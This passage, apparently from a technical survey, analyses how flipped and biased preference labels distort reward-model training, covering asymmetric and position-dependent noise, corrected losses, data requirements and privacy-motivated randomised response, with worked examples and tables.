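Each shared pair gives the ratio of two trusts, and the chains extend these ratios to all annotators and all gaps. But the common scale remains unknown, so the data can show that one annotator is twice as erratic as another but not how erratic either is. Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by setting the largest trust to 1 in absolute value, which is a convention, like setting T = 1.

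The sign matters more in practice, because a policy trained on a reversed reward would learn the wrong behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues tested which sign training recovers in simulations with four annotators, who each labelled 256 pairs. A reliable annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model, an adversarial one followed it with every reward gap reversed, and a random one had zero trust. They trained on each mixture of annotators 200 times from each of two starting points. The table gives the share of runs in which the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

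| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With a zero start, all annotators have equal trust and the reward model scores all responses equally, so the majority of annotators determines the direction of the first step. Later steps increase trust in annotators who agree with that direction. Pooling labels from three reliable annotators and one adversarial annotator is equivalent to a 25% flip rate, while pooling labels from one reliable and three adversarial annotators is equivalent to 75%. Assuming a reliable majority therefore means assuming that the overall flip rate is below 1/2. With a large random start, the reward model already has a direction before training, and training often reinforces it.

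The simulations also go beyond the theorem, since no two annotators labelled the same pair. The annotators' data affect one another only through the shared reward function. Hosseini and colleagues describe this link as an optimisation mechanism, not an identifiability result. The learned reward had the same mathematical form as the true one, which probably helped.

In another test, one annotator behaved adversarially with probability 25% or 50% on each label and reliably otherwise, which is the flip equation with those values of ε. With a zero start, the learned trust was near zero or slightly positive and the reward model had the right orientation in every run, but with a large random start, the orientation was right in only about 16% to 39% of runs. Even when the orientation is right, we cannot tell from a small trust value whether an annotator flips labels or has a high temperature.

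### Pairs with known answers

On a pair with a known true gap, the share of labels for the worse response is

1 − p̃ = ε + (1−2ε)σ(−Δ).

The second term is negligible if the gap is large enough. At a flip rate of 10%, the share of labels favoring the worse response is 13.8% for a gap of 3 and 10.1% for a gap of 7. Labels on a pair with one correct answer and one page of gibberish therefore give an almost direct estimate of ε.

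If labellers get 40 of 400 obvious comparisons wrong, the estimated flip rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A flip rate between 7% and 13% puts the true gap of the 70/30 pair between 1.01 and 1.21. Estimating the flip rate to a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 144 labels on obvious pairs, compared with 19,500 on a loop of comparisons with gaps of 1, 1 and 2.

Less obvious pairs also work if someone knows the true preference probability p. Solving the flip equation gives

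ε = (p − p̃)/(2p − 1).

At a true gap of 1, any error in p̃ produces an error more than twice as large in the estimate of ε, and at a true gap of 0, p̃ gives no information about ε.

The calculation assumes that labellers make mistakes as often on ordinary pairs as on the test pairs. If they recognise the tests and pay more attention, the estimated flip rate will be too low for the rest of the data. If their errors instead follow a temperature, becoming rarer as the gap in quality grows, they will make almost none on obvious pairs, and the estimated flip rate will be close to zero. That estimate would be correct, but it wouldn't measure how erratic the labellers are on close pairs.

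### Small clean data sets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use trusted labels in a harder setting, where error rates differ across responses. They study labels for single responses, such as likes, and leave pairs to future work. For a response x, a true "good" label becomes "bad" with probability μ(x), and a true "bad" label becomes "good" with probability ν(x). They note that these rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so they assume they also have a small set of clean labels, from sources such as expert audits or repeated annotation.

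One neural network estimates the two error rates for each noisy example and uses them to estimate the true label from the noisy one. Training brings the joint distribution of responses and estimated labels close to that of the clean data, using optimal transport to measure the difference. A second network then learns the reward with a loss corrected for the estimated error rates. If those rates are exactly right and always sum to less than 1, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

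The guarantee for the error rates requires stronger assumptions. Suppose that 75% of responses of some kind are truly good but only 60% of their noisy labels are positive. Error rates of μ = 0.2 and ν = 0 would explain this, and so would rates of 0.3 each. If the noise were symmetric, both rates would have to be 0.3, but Pan and colleagues allow them to differ, so the two percentages aren't enough to determine the rates. To supply the missing information, their proof assumes that training matches noisy examples to very similar clean ones, that both true labels occur among those neighbours, and that the estimated labels converge to the correct values for truly good and truly bad responses separately.

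Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the clean training labels and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. On the HelpSteer data set, CleanRM explained 34% of the variation in the clean test labels, compared with 10% for a version that used a single symmetric error rate. Training directly on the noisy labels did worse than always predicting the average. These results are good evidence that a single rate is inadequate when the true rates vary, but the rates were simulated and may not resemble those of human labellers.

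### Response times and stated strength

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the 70/30 example, slow answers would suggest a weak preference, and fast answers would suggest a strong preference with many flipped labels.

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can also replace assumptions about the distribution of random disturbances. Without such assumptions, even a majority of choices doesn't show which option is better. Suppose a person's impressions favour A by 1 unit 60% of the time and favour B by 3 units the other 40%. A wins most choices, although B is better by 0.6 units on average. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out because it assumes symmetric disturbances. But if larger differences produce faster decisions, the fastest choices will favour B, which shows that the majority is misleading.

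Their sufficient condition is a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance, a way of ranking distributions. It compares how often A and B are chosen before each possible deadline. If A is chosen at least as often as B by every deadline, then impressions of any given strength or greater favour A at least as often as B, so A is at least as good on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard models from economics and psychology generate data that satisfy the condition. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times also make it possible to predict choice probabilities for new pairs.

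Symmetric flips that are unrelated to timing only multiply A's lead at each deadline by 1−2ε, so the condition still holds. The condition alone doesn't give the flip rate, ε. To estimate ε, an analyst could find pairs that people typically decide very quickly and assume that the preference on those pairs is overwhelming. The share of minority labels on them should then be close to ε. Selecting the fastest individual labels instead would be a mistake, because people who click without reading are also fast.

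*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train reward models. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those within each group from fastest to slowest. It then fits rewards so that the chosen response tends to have the higher reward, and the gap between the two rewards tends to be larger for faster decisions. The method assumes only that faster decisions indicate stronger preferences within each group, so annotators can work at different speeds. With one comparison per group, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

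In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength by agreement between annotators. Neither test shows how well the method works with real annotators' response times.

ResponseRank doesn't include a flip rate, so a quick misclick counts as a strong preference for the wrong response and can do more damage than in ordinary training. Suppose a reward model correctly assigns a gap of 3 to a pair, but the label is flipped. The ordinary loss on that label is 3.05. If the flipped label is also the faster of two comparisons, and the model gives the chosen response in the other comparison a lead of 1, the flipped label's term in the ResponseRank loss is 4.33.

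Annotators could also state how strong their preference is, though Kaufmann and colleagues caution that this takes extra work and that people may find it hard to judge. If "much better" meant that nearly everyone would agree, disagreements between two annotators on those pairs would come almost entirely from flipped labels. The two would disagree on about 2ε(1−ε) of the pairs, or 18% when the flip rate ε is 10%, because either label could be the flipped one.

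### Learning flips and preferences together

Some methods try to learn the flip rates and the preferences from the same labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose flipping-aware DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that predicts a flip rate for each pair from features such as response length. It alternates between updating these flip rates and the language model.

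If the flip rates are known, minimising the corrected loss on noisy data provably gives the same preferences as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data. If the preference model is already correct, training the flip model provably converges quickly to the right parameters. This second result also requires features that vary enough and pairs that stay a minimum distance from ties, where flips would have no visible effect.

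Each result assumes what the other is meant to estimate, so together they don't show that the alternating method reaches the correct values. For the 70/30 pair, a preference model that starts at 75% implies a flip rate of 10%, while one that starts at 100% implies 30%. If the model has already fitted the noisy labels and starts at 70%, it implies a flip rate of zero, and the next update makes no correction.

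Xu and colleagues train the flip model first, while the language model is still early in training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. This can help identify unusual labels, but when flips are random and symmetric, the general pattern in the data is already the shrunken preference rate.

In experiments with 20% of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a data set of paired responses, the warm-up raised accuracy on clean test pairs from 77–85% to 97–99%. At a 40% flip rate, flipping-aware DPO reached 98.8%, while ordinary DPO fell to 58.6%.

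To create these flips, the researchers used a simulated noise model that scored each pair based on its features, and they reversed the label whenever the score passed a threshold. Because the flips were not random, the flip model could learn which kinds of pairs had reversed labels. HH_Golden also contains very few weak preferences that could be mistaken for flips, since ordinary DPO trained on the original labels predicts 98.9% of its test pairs correctly. The second data set, UltraFeedback, has more closely matched pairs, but Xu and colleagues removed those with the smallest score differences between responses before adding flips.

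## What does asymmetric noise do?

When label flips favor one response more often than the other, they shift the estimated rewards as well as shrinking them. The worse response can then win most of the recorded labels in a direct comparison, which never happens with symmetric flips at a rate below 1/2.

Call the response that benefits from the errors the favoured response. It might be the one on the left of the screen, the longer one or the one from a better-known model. Let a be the flip rate when the labeller truly prefers the favoured response, and b the flip rate when the labeller prefers the other. If labellers truly prefer the favoured response with probability p, its observed preference rate is

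p̃ = (1−a)p + b(1−p) = b + (1−a−b)p.

This equation becomes the flip equation when a and b both equal ε. In its general form, it is the survey model of Hausman and colleagues, with b in place of α₀ and a in place of α₁.

Suppose a = 0 and b = 0.2, so preferences for the favoured response never flip, but one in five preferences for the other response does. If the two responses are equally good, the favoured one gets 60% of the labels. The fitted gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though the true gap is 0.

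### A shift and a shrinkage

The two effects are easiest to see in the margin, the share of labels for the favoured response minus the share for the other:

2p̃ − 1 = (b−a) + (1−a−b)(2p−1).

The factor 1−a−b shrinks the true margin, as symmetric flips do. The term b−a then shifts every pair's margin by the same amount, 20 percentage points in this example. The table compares the result with symmetric flips at 10%, which also multiply the margin by 0.8.

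| True lead of the favoured response | Share of labels for it | Fitted gap | Fitted gap, 10% symmetric flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 21.4% | −1.30 | −2.05 |
| −2 | 29.5% | −0.87 | −1.42 |
| −1 | 41.5% | −0.34 | −0.78 |
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 78.5% | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 2.25 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 4.23 | 2.05 |

However bad the favoured response is, it gets at least a share b of the labels, so its fitted gap never falls below log(b/(1−b)), which is −1.39 here. The fitted gap has no upper limit, because preferences for the favoured response never flip. When the favoured response is much better, the model overstates the gap by about 0.22.

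The favoured response loses its majority only when p̃ drops below 1/2. Solving for the true gap at that point gives

Δ = log((1−2b)/(1−2a)),

or −0.51 in the example. A favoured response that is worse by 0.3 gets 54% of the labels, and a reward model trained on that pair alone would rank it first. With b = 0.4 and a still zero, the favoured response keeps its majority until it is worse by 1.61.

The overall share of flipped labels isn't enough to detect any of this. On evenly matched pairs, flip rates of 0% in one direction and 20% in the other flip as many labels as a symmetric rate of 10%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data are noisy. Even if all of those labels were flipped, the total wouldn't be enough to tell whether the errors cancel between responses or mostly favor one kind of response.

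### Errors tied to position

Suppose the errors favour whichever response is on the left. Let p now be the probability that labellers truly prefer response A, and write c for 1−a−b. When A is on the left, its recorded share is b + cp. When A is on the right, B is the favoured response and gets b + c(1−p), which leaves A with

1 − b − c(1−p) = a + cp.

If a coin toss decides the order before each comparison, A is on the left half the time. Its overall share is the average of the two:

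½(b + cp) + ½(a + cp) = (a+b)/2 + (1−a−b)p.

This is the flip equation with ε = (a+b)/2. So if the response order is random and the reward model does not see it, position errors have the same effect as symmetric flips at the average of the two rates. With a = 0, b = 0.2 and a true gap of 1, A gets 78.5% of the labels when it is on the left and 58.5% when it is on the right. The average is 68.5%, the same as with 10% symmetric flips.

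Randomizing the order removes the shift but not the shrinkage, so rankings can still reverse on a sparse comparison graph. The proof also assumes that swapping A and B doesn't change a or b. The values of a and b can differ between pairs, but then each pair has its own symmetric flip rate.

Showing the same pair in both orders makes it possible to measure the difference between the two flip rates without any assumption about the logistic curve. A's win rate on the left minus its win rate on the right is (b + cp) − (a + cp) = b − a, whatever the true gap. The comparison does not give the sum of the flip rates, which determines the shrinkage.

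If the order is unbalanced, part of the shift remains. When A is on the left in a share w of comparisons, its recorded share is

a + w(b−a) + (1−a−b)p.

If the error rates stay the same but A appears on the left three quarters of the time, the labels for a true tie split 55/45 in A's favor, which gives A a spurious reward bonus of 0.20.

The standard remedy comes from sport, where the home team has an advantage. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package* applies the same idea to people who tend to choose the item on the left. The effect multiplies the odds of the first item by a constant γ. In terms of rewards, this adds an offset g = log γ to the gap, so labellers prefer the left response with probability

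σ(Δ + g).

The analyst estimates the order effect g together with the rewards and then discards it. The software described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) offers this effect as an option.

An offset works well if position influences the labeller's judgement, but it does not describe flips exactly. With an offset of 0.41, moving A from right to left raises A's share of the labels by 20 points on a tie but by only 1.5 points when A is better by 4, because a strong preference outweighs the effect of position. With flips, the rise is 20 points in both cases. Showing some pairs with a large quality gap in both orders would help to distinguish an offset from flips.

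If the errors are flips, the offset also corrects little of the shrinkage. In the example with a true gap of 1, fitting the two shares of 78.5% and 58.5% gives an offset of 0.48 and an estimated gap of 0.82, compared with 0.78 when position is ignored. Recovering the full gap requires the formula with a and b.

The order also has to vary within each pair. If A is always on the left of B, their comparisons determine only the sum Δ + g. Comparisons with a third response can separate the two terms, but symmetric flips can then create a false position effect. Suppose A is always on the left of B and C, and B is always on the left of C. Without flips, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C add up to g more than the log-odds for A over C. If the true gaps are 1, 1 and 2 and there is no position effect, 10% symmetric flips would lead the analyst to estimate g at 0.14. Showing each pair in both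 orders equally often avoids this.

Position also affects labels that come from language models. *LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test in which a Gemini model chose the better of two programs' interpretations of a search query. Its accuracy was 87.9% when the order was shuffled and 83.3% when one program's output always came first. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 with shuffling and 0.64 without it. Shuffling stops the errors from always helping the same program, although the judge remains just as biased on a single comparison.

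A single offset may be too simple for such judges. *Fragile preferences* finds that language models tend to favour the first position when the options are good and the last position when they are poor. When choosing between colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two of four quality tiers and the last option in the bottom two. Claude 3 Haiku switched after the top tier, and Llama 3 8B after the third. Choices between résumés followed a similar pattern. An offset fitted to all the tiers would average these opposite effects and could be near zero even when position affected most of the choices. The offset could instead vary with quality, much as sports analysts sometimes give each team its own home advantage, but it would then take more data to estimate.

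### Errors tied to features

Shuffling the responses' positions on the screen doesn't help if the errors favour the longer response, because that response is longer on either side. A reward model's input includes the text of both responses but not their positions, so it can learn to reward length but not position.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common sources of error in preference data, including verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where labellers prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Neither bias strictly flips a label, because a labeller taken in by a long answer really does prefer it, and the label records that preference correctly. If length adds a constant g to the labeller's impression of an answer, the labels have the same probabilities as those of a labeller who sincerely values length at g. No statistical method can therefore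 tell from these labels alone whether the length bonus is a mistake. Someone has to decide what the reward should measure and then collect labels that measure it, for example by having experts check the facts.

Flips that depend on length can show up in pairs where one response is much better than the other. Suppose the longer response's reward is lower by 4. If labellers have a genuine preference for length worth 0.41, the longer response wins 2.7% of the labels. If the labels are instead flipped with a = 0 and b = 0.2, it wins 21.4%. Such a high win rate for a much worse response suggests that labellers are choosing by length without reading.

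Comparing every pair equally often guarantees the correct ranking under symmetric flips, but not when the flips depend on length. Suppose that n responses all have different lengths and that the longer one is always the favoured response. In a round where labellers compare every pair once, let W_i be response i's expected wins without flips and F_i the number of responses shorter than i. Its expected number of recorded wins is

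W̃_i = (1−a−b)W_i + a(n−1) + (b−a)F_i.

The last term, which is zero under symmetric flips, adds b−a wins to each response for every shorter rival. The table uses the four responses from the earlier ranking example, again with a = 0 and b = 0.2. The best response is the shortest.

| Response | True reward | Shorter rivals | Wins per round, no flips | Recorded wins per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
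| A | 6 | 0 | 2.70 | 2.16 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| D | 2.5 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by recorded wins, so it puts B above A even though A still wins 58.5% of their direct comparisons. B's lead comes from its wins against C and D, where its length protects it from flips while A loses a fifth of its wins.

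A model that scores responses by their features fits the shift as a weight on length. Suppose the longer response is better by 1 in half of the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, and the model has one weight for quality and a fixed bonus for being the longer response. The fitted gaps of 1.29 and −0.34 then give a length bonus of 0.48, although the true bonus is zero. The fitted bonus rises to 0.69 if the responses differ in quality by 2, and to 1.46 if they differ by 4. Choosing pairs with larger quality gaps therefore increases the length bonus, even if the labellers' flip rates stay the same.

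Papers on noisy labels often call errors instance-dependent if their rate varies with the content of the example, but this term covers noise with very different effects. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If the extra errors are equally likely in both directions, they don't change which response the majority prefers in each pair, and when they cluster near ties they resemble a higher temperature. Xu and colleagues list distraction and malicious changes to the data as possible causes of flips. A distracted labeller has no particular reason to favour one response, but someone who alters labels to promote a product has a reason to favour responses that help it.

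### Can asymmetric noise be treated as symmetric?

Asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise only when the order of the responses is random. Nishimori and colleagues state the equivalence as a lemma in their 2025 paper on symmetric losses. If it held in general, the sigmoid and ramp losses would preserve rankings under both kinds of noise. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeats in its abstract that asymmetric preference noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise".

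In the lemma, labels flip at rate a if the labeller truly prefers the first response in a pair and at rate b if the labeller truly prefers the second, with both rates below 1/2. The proof begins with the fact that swapping the two responses changes the sign of the reward model's gap but not its size. Swapping them and reversing the label therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

Next, the proof tosses a fair coin for each ordered pair. On heads, it swaps the responses and reverses both the true and the recorded label. After this step the true label favours the first response half the time. The proof then calculates the overall flip rate. If π is the share of all comparisons in which the labeller originally preferred the first response, the rate is

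πa + (1−π)b,

whichever response the true label now favours. From this the proof concludes that the noise is symmetric.

The calculation is correct, but it averages the flip rate over all pairs, and the results for symmetric noise need the two rates to be equal within each pair. Suppose there are only two responses, A is always shown first, labellers truly prefer A 40% of the time, a = 0 and b = 0.4. A's recorded share is

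0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%.

The lemma's symmetric rate is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At that rate, the flip equation gives A a share of 0.24 + 0.52 × 0.4 = 44.8%, so B would rank first. Under the asymmetric noise, 64% of the recorded labels favour A, so the logistic, sigmoid and ramp losses all rank A first, although B is truly better.

The coin toss cannot fix this because it comes after the labelling. By then, labelling errors have already flipped 40% of preferences for B and none for A, and the toss changes only which response the data set lists first. A coin toss before labelling would work, because it would change which response benefits from the labellers' errors. Both π and the share of comparisons with A on the left would then be 1/2, the lemma's rate would be 0.2, and A's recorded share would be 44%, as the flip equation gives.

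The counterexample also holds when A is only sometimes first. If A is first in a share w of comparisons, its recorded share of wins is 0.24 + 0.4w, which is a majority whenever w is above 65%. A weaker labeller bias, with smaller error rates, produces the same reversal on closer pairs.

Nishimori and colleagues illustrate asymmetric noise with labellers who favour outputs from GPT-4. If the data set always lists the GPT-4 output first, the lemma's noise model applies, but the flips help GPT-4 in every comparison, as they help A in the counterexample. If the order is random, the lemma's noise model does not apply, because the flip rates depend on which response came from GPT-4, not on which came first. In either case, the reward model can learn to score GPT-4's style higher.

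Their 2025 experiments flip labels at the same rate whichever response is preferred, so the results support using symmetric losses against symmetric noise but do not test the lemma.

### Errors that depend on the explanatory variables

Nobody has the true rewards for real preference data, so the damage such errors do there is hard to measure. The nearest comparison is Meyer and Mittag's food stamp study, which covers both the errors households actually made and simulated random errors.

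The analysis covers 5,945 households in the American Community Survey and 2,791 in the Current Population Survey, all in Illinois or Maryland with incomes below twice the poverty line. A probit model predicts whether a household receives food stamps from its income, whether its head is 50 or older, and which state it is in. In the American Community Survey, the real errors made the income and age coefficients 18% and 3% too large, whereas random errors shrank them by 21% and 22%. In the Current Population Survey, the real errors made the income coefficient 12% too large and the age coefficient 7% too small, whereas random errors shrank both by about 32%.

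The dependence on household characteristics happened to offset much of the shrinkage here. It could equally have added to it. Meyer and Mittag derive a formula for the linear probability model that shows how the direction arises. For one feature x with an average of zero, the bias in its coefficient is

(P₊x₊ − P₋x₋)/variance of x,

where P₊ is the share of all cases that are a false "yes" and x₊ is the average of x among them, while P₋ and x₋ are the same for a false "no".

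The formula also gives the 60/40 split at the start of this section. In that example, the responses are equally good and appear in random order. A "yes" is a label for the first response, and x is 1 if the first response is longer and −1 if the second is. With a = 0 and b = 0.2, 5% of comparisons have a false "yes", always with x = 1, and another 5% have a false "no", always with x = −1. The variance of x is 1, so the bias is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The estimated probability of a label for the first response is therefore 0.6 when it is longer and 0.4 when it is shorter.

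None of the coefficients in the food stamp data changed sign. In simulations with 30% of the outcomes wrong, Meyer and Mittag varied the correlation between the errors and one feature from about −0.54 to 0.54, and that feature's coefficient changed sign only near one end of that range. But both features in the simulation had substantial true effects. A feature with little or no true effect, as length may have in a reward model, can get the wrong sign even if its correlation with the errors is much weaker.

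Corrections that assumed constant error rates mostly made the estimates worse. The table shows each coefficient divided by the one estimated from the administrative records, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Income, American Community Survey | Age, American Community Survey | Income, Current Population Survey | Age, Current Population Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
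| Constant rates estimated from the survey | 3.13 | 2.04 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Constant rates set to the true averages | 1.57 | 1.30 | 1.97 | 1.46 |
| Rates predicted for each household | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The second row uses the 1998 method of Hausman and colleagues, which infers the error rates from the shape of the curve. In the American Community Survey, it estimated that 61% of recipients failed to report their benefits, when the true figure was 26%. In the Current Population Survey, it found almost no errors, although 39% of recipients had failed to report, so its estimates hardly differ from the uncorrected ones. Supplying the correct average rates instead made the coefficients too large, because this removed the shrinkage that random errors would have caused, much of which the real errors had already offset.

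The symmetric correction for reward gaps can fail in the same way. Suppose an analyst learns that 10% of the labels on evenly matched pairs are flips and assumes the noise is symmetric, when in fact a = 0 and b = 0.2. The uncorrected model gives the favoured response a bonus of 0.41 on a tie, and the correction raises it to 0.51. If the favoured response is better by 1, the correction changes the fitted gap from 1.29 to 1.78. If it is better by 2, the correction has no solution, because its recorded share is above 90%, which is impossible under 10% symmetric flips. The correction helps when the favoured response is worse by 2, moving the gap from −0.87 to −1.13. An analyst who knew both rates could recover the true probability on every pair from p = (p̃−b)/(1−a−b).

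The method in the last row of the table uses households with known records to model who misreports, then predicts each household's error rates. It did well here partly because Meyer and Mittag fitted the error model to the same households they used to estimate the coefficients they were correcting. In their simulations with random errors, where there was no dependence to model, the method did worse than no correction. Estimating the error and outcome models together was more reliable, but it requires some households with both survey answers and records.

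Meyer and Mittag also fitted the error model in Illinois and used it to correct estimates for Maryland, where households misreported in a similar but statistically different way. All three methods that let the error rates vary between households still came closer to the true coefficients than no correction did, by Meyer and Mittag's overall measure of distance.

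## How much more data does noise demand, and do trained models follow the theory?

If an analyst knows that 10% of labels flip, measuring the gap between two evenly matched responses takes 1.6 times as many labels as it would without flips. Measuring a gap of 4 takes nine times as many. These factors assume that the analyst fits the right equation and that the model doesn't memorise individual labels. Neural networks can memorise them, and in one experiment with handwritten digits, a standard reward model was no more accurate on new pairs than the faulty labels it was trained on.

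### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If each label carries information I, the best estimate from n labels has a standard error of about 1/√(nI), so halving the information doubles the number of labels required. For a label with two possible outcomes,

I = (slope of p̃ with respect to Δ)²/(p̃(1−p̃)).

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap visibly changes the share of labels. The denominator is the random variation of a single label.

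Without flips, the slope and the variation both equal σ(Δ)(1−σ(Δ)), so the information does too. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Flips at a known rate multiply the slope by 1−2ε and change the variation to ε(1−ε) + (1−2ε)²σ(Δ)(1−σ(Δ)). Dividing the information without flips by the information with them gives the factor by which the number of labels has to grow:

1 + ε(1−ε)/((1−2ε)² σ(Δ)(1−σ(Δ))).

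At a tie this simplifies to 1/(1−2ε)².

| True gap Δ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 58 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26 | 75 | 341 |

To estimate a reward gap with a standard error of 0.1, an analyst needs 400 labels when the true gap is zero and no labels are flipped, or 625 if 10% are flipped. When the true gap is 4, these numbers rise to about 5,700 and 51,000.

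Noise increases the number of labels needed most when the gap is large, because the only evidence of a large gap's size is how rarely the worse response wins, and at a flip rate of 10% most of its recorded wins are errors. At a gap of 4, even a 1% flip rate increases the number of labels needed by 58%, about as much as a 10% flip rate does at a tie.

Finding out which response is better takes far fewer labels than measuring the gap. At a gap of 4 with 10% flips, the majority of five labels is right 98.7% of the time, slightly more often than a single label without flips. At a gap of 0.5, it takes about 42 labels without flips and 68 with them for the majority to be right 95% of the time, again a factor of 1.6.

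### The cost of an unknown flip rate

If the flip rate is unknown, no number of labels on a single pair is enough to estimate its reward gap. With several kinds of pair, the number of extra labels needed to make up for not knowing the flip rate depends on how much the pairs' reward gaps differ.

In the earlier case, each worked example adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. Half the comparisons are between answers that differ by two worked examples (a reward gap of 1), and half are between answers that differ by four (a gap of 2). Estimating the value of a worked example with a standard error of 10% takes about 320 comparisons without flips and 680 with flips at a known rate of 10%. If the analyst also has to estimate the flip rate, it takes about 17,900.

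A higher value per example moves the recorded shares away from 1/2, while a higher flip rate moves them back toward it. At gaps of 1 and 2 the two effects nearly cancel, so many combinations of value and flip rate fit the data almost equally well. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98.

Lopsided pairs help here because they make the flip rate easier to estimate, though they provide little information about the value of an example. If the second half of the comparisons differ by eight examples (a gap of 4) instead of four, the analyst needs about 1,400 comparisons when the flip rate is known and 2,800 when it isn't.

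### Correcting the loss

An analyst who knows the flip rate can also keep the Bradley–Terry model and correct the loss. In their 2024 work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), Chowdhury and colleagues replace the loss on each label with

((1−ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label)/(1−2ε).

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the model scores the response the labeller truly prefers 3 points above the other. The ordinary loss is 0.05 if the label is intact and 3.05 if it has flipped. The corrected loss is −0.33 if the label is intact and 3.42 if it has flipped. Averaged over flips, the corrected loss is 0.05, which equals the ordinary loss on the true preference. With unlimited data, training therefore reaches the same result as it would with clean labels.

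The correction makes individual losses more variable, so training needs more data. If a reward is a weighted sum of d features, the error in the weights after n comparisons is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/(1−2ε)) × √(d/n).

Matching this bound's clean-label value takes 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as for a tie. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the flip rate is known, the features and weights are bounded, and the compared responses vary in every direction of the feature space. For a neural network, the bound contains an extra term that does not go to zero as the data grows.

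At ε = 0.1, the bound gives a factor of 1.6, while the Fisher calculation gives a factor of 9 at a gap of 4. They differ because they start from different estimates of how many comparisons are needed with clean labels. In the bound, that number grows with the square of 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap the model allows. If that gap is 4, 1/γ is about 57. In the Fisher calculation, the number grows only with 1/γ. The bound therefore greatly overstates how many clean comparisons lopsided pairs need, so its ratio understates how much more data flips require for those pairs.

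Fitting the flip equation by maximum likelihood uses the labels more efficiently than the corrected loss does. In the data with gaps of 1 and 4, the corrected loss needs 1.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision, because it does not give less weight to lopsided pairs with uninformative labels. However, the maximum likelihood loss is not convex, so training may settle on a poor solution. The loss is concave where the model scores the recorded winner below the loser by more than ½ log((1−ε)/ε), which is 1.1 at ε = 0.1.

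### Flips added on purpose

Some of the best theory on flipped labels comes from privacy research, where the flip rate is known because a program adds the flips. Labellers may want to keep their preferences private, so the program reverses each label with a fixed probability before sending it. This technique, called randomised response, lets a labeller deny any recorded preference.

Its strength is measured by a privacy budget b. Whatever label arrives, it can be at most e^b times as likely under one true preference as under the other. The matching flip rate is 1/(1+e^b), so

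b = log((1−ε)/ε).

The privacy budget is also the largest reward gap that a model can fit if it doesn't account for the flipped labels. With a budget of 1, the program flips 26.9% of labels, and the fitted gap can't exceed 1.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove an upper bound for the same corrected loss, together with a lower bound for any method that works from labels protected in this way. Their ε denotes the privacy budget. In terms of the flip rate, the lower bound makes the average squared error at least a constant times

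(d/n) × (1 + ε²/(1−2ε)²).

As the flip rate ε approaches 1/2, the lower bound grows in proportion to 1/(1−2ε)², as does the square of the upper bound. No method can therefore avoid this growth. The two bounds still differ by a factor that increases exponentially with the largest possible reward gap.

Strong privacy requires many more labels. On close pairs, a privacy budget of 1 multiplies the number required by 4.7, a budget of 0.5 by 17 and a budget of 0.1 by 400. Chowdhury and colleagues ran simulations at these three budgets with 1,000 to 10,000 labels. The errors fell as the number of labels grew, but remained larger than without privacy. At a budget of 0.1, 10,000 labels carry only about as much information on close pairs as 25 unflipped ones.

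If labellers trust the data collector, the collector can keep the labels intact and add random noise once, to the training objective. This method needs less data than randomised response. A hundred times more data reduces its extra error by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 for randomised response.

The later paper *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) covers labels that are both private and corrupted, including by corruption that happens after the private flips, for both reward models and DPO. The order matters because correcting for the flips also enlarges any shift introduced after them. With a privacy budget of 1, if an attacker shifts the share of labels for one response by one percentage point before the flips, the corrected share is off by one point. If the attacker does this after the flips, the corrected share is off by 2.2 points.

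### Bias from small samples

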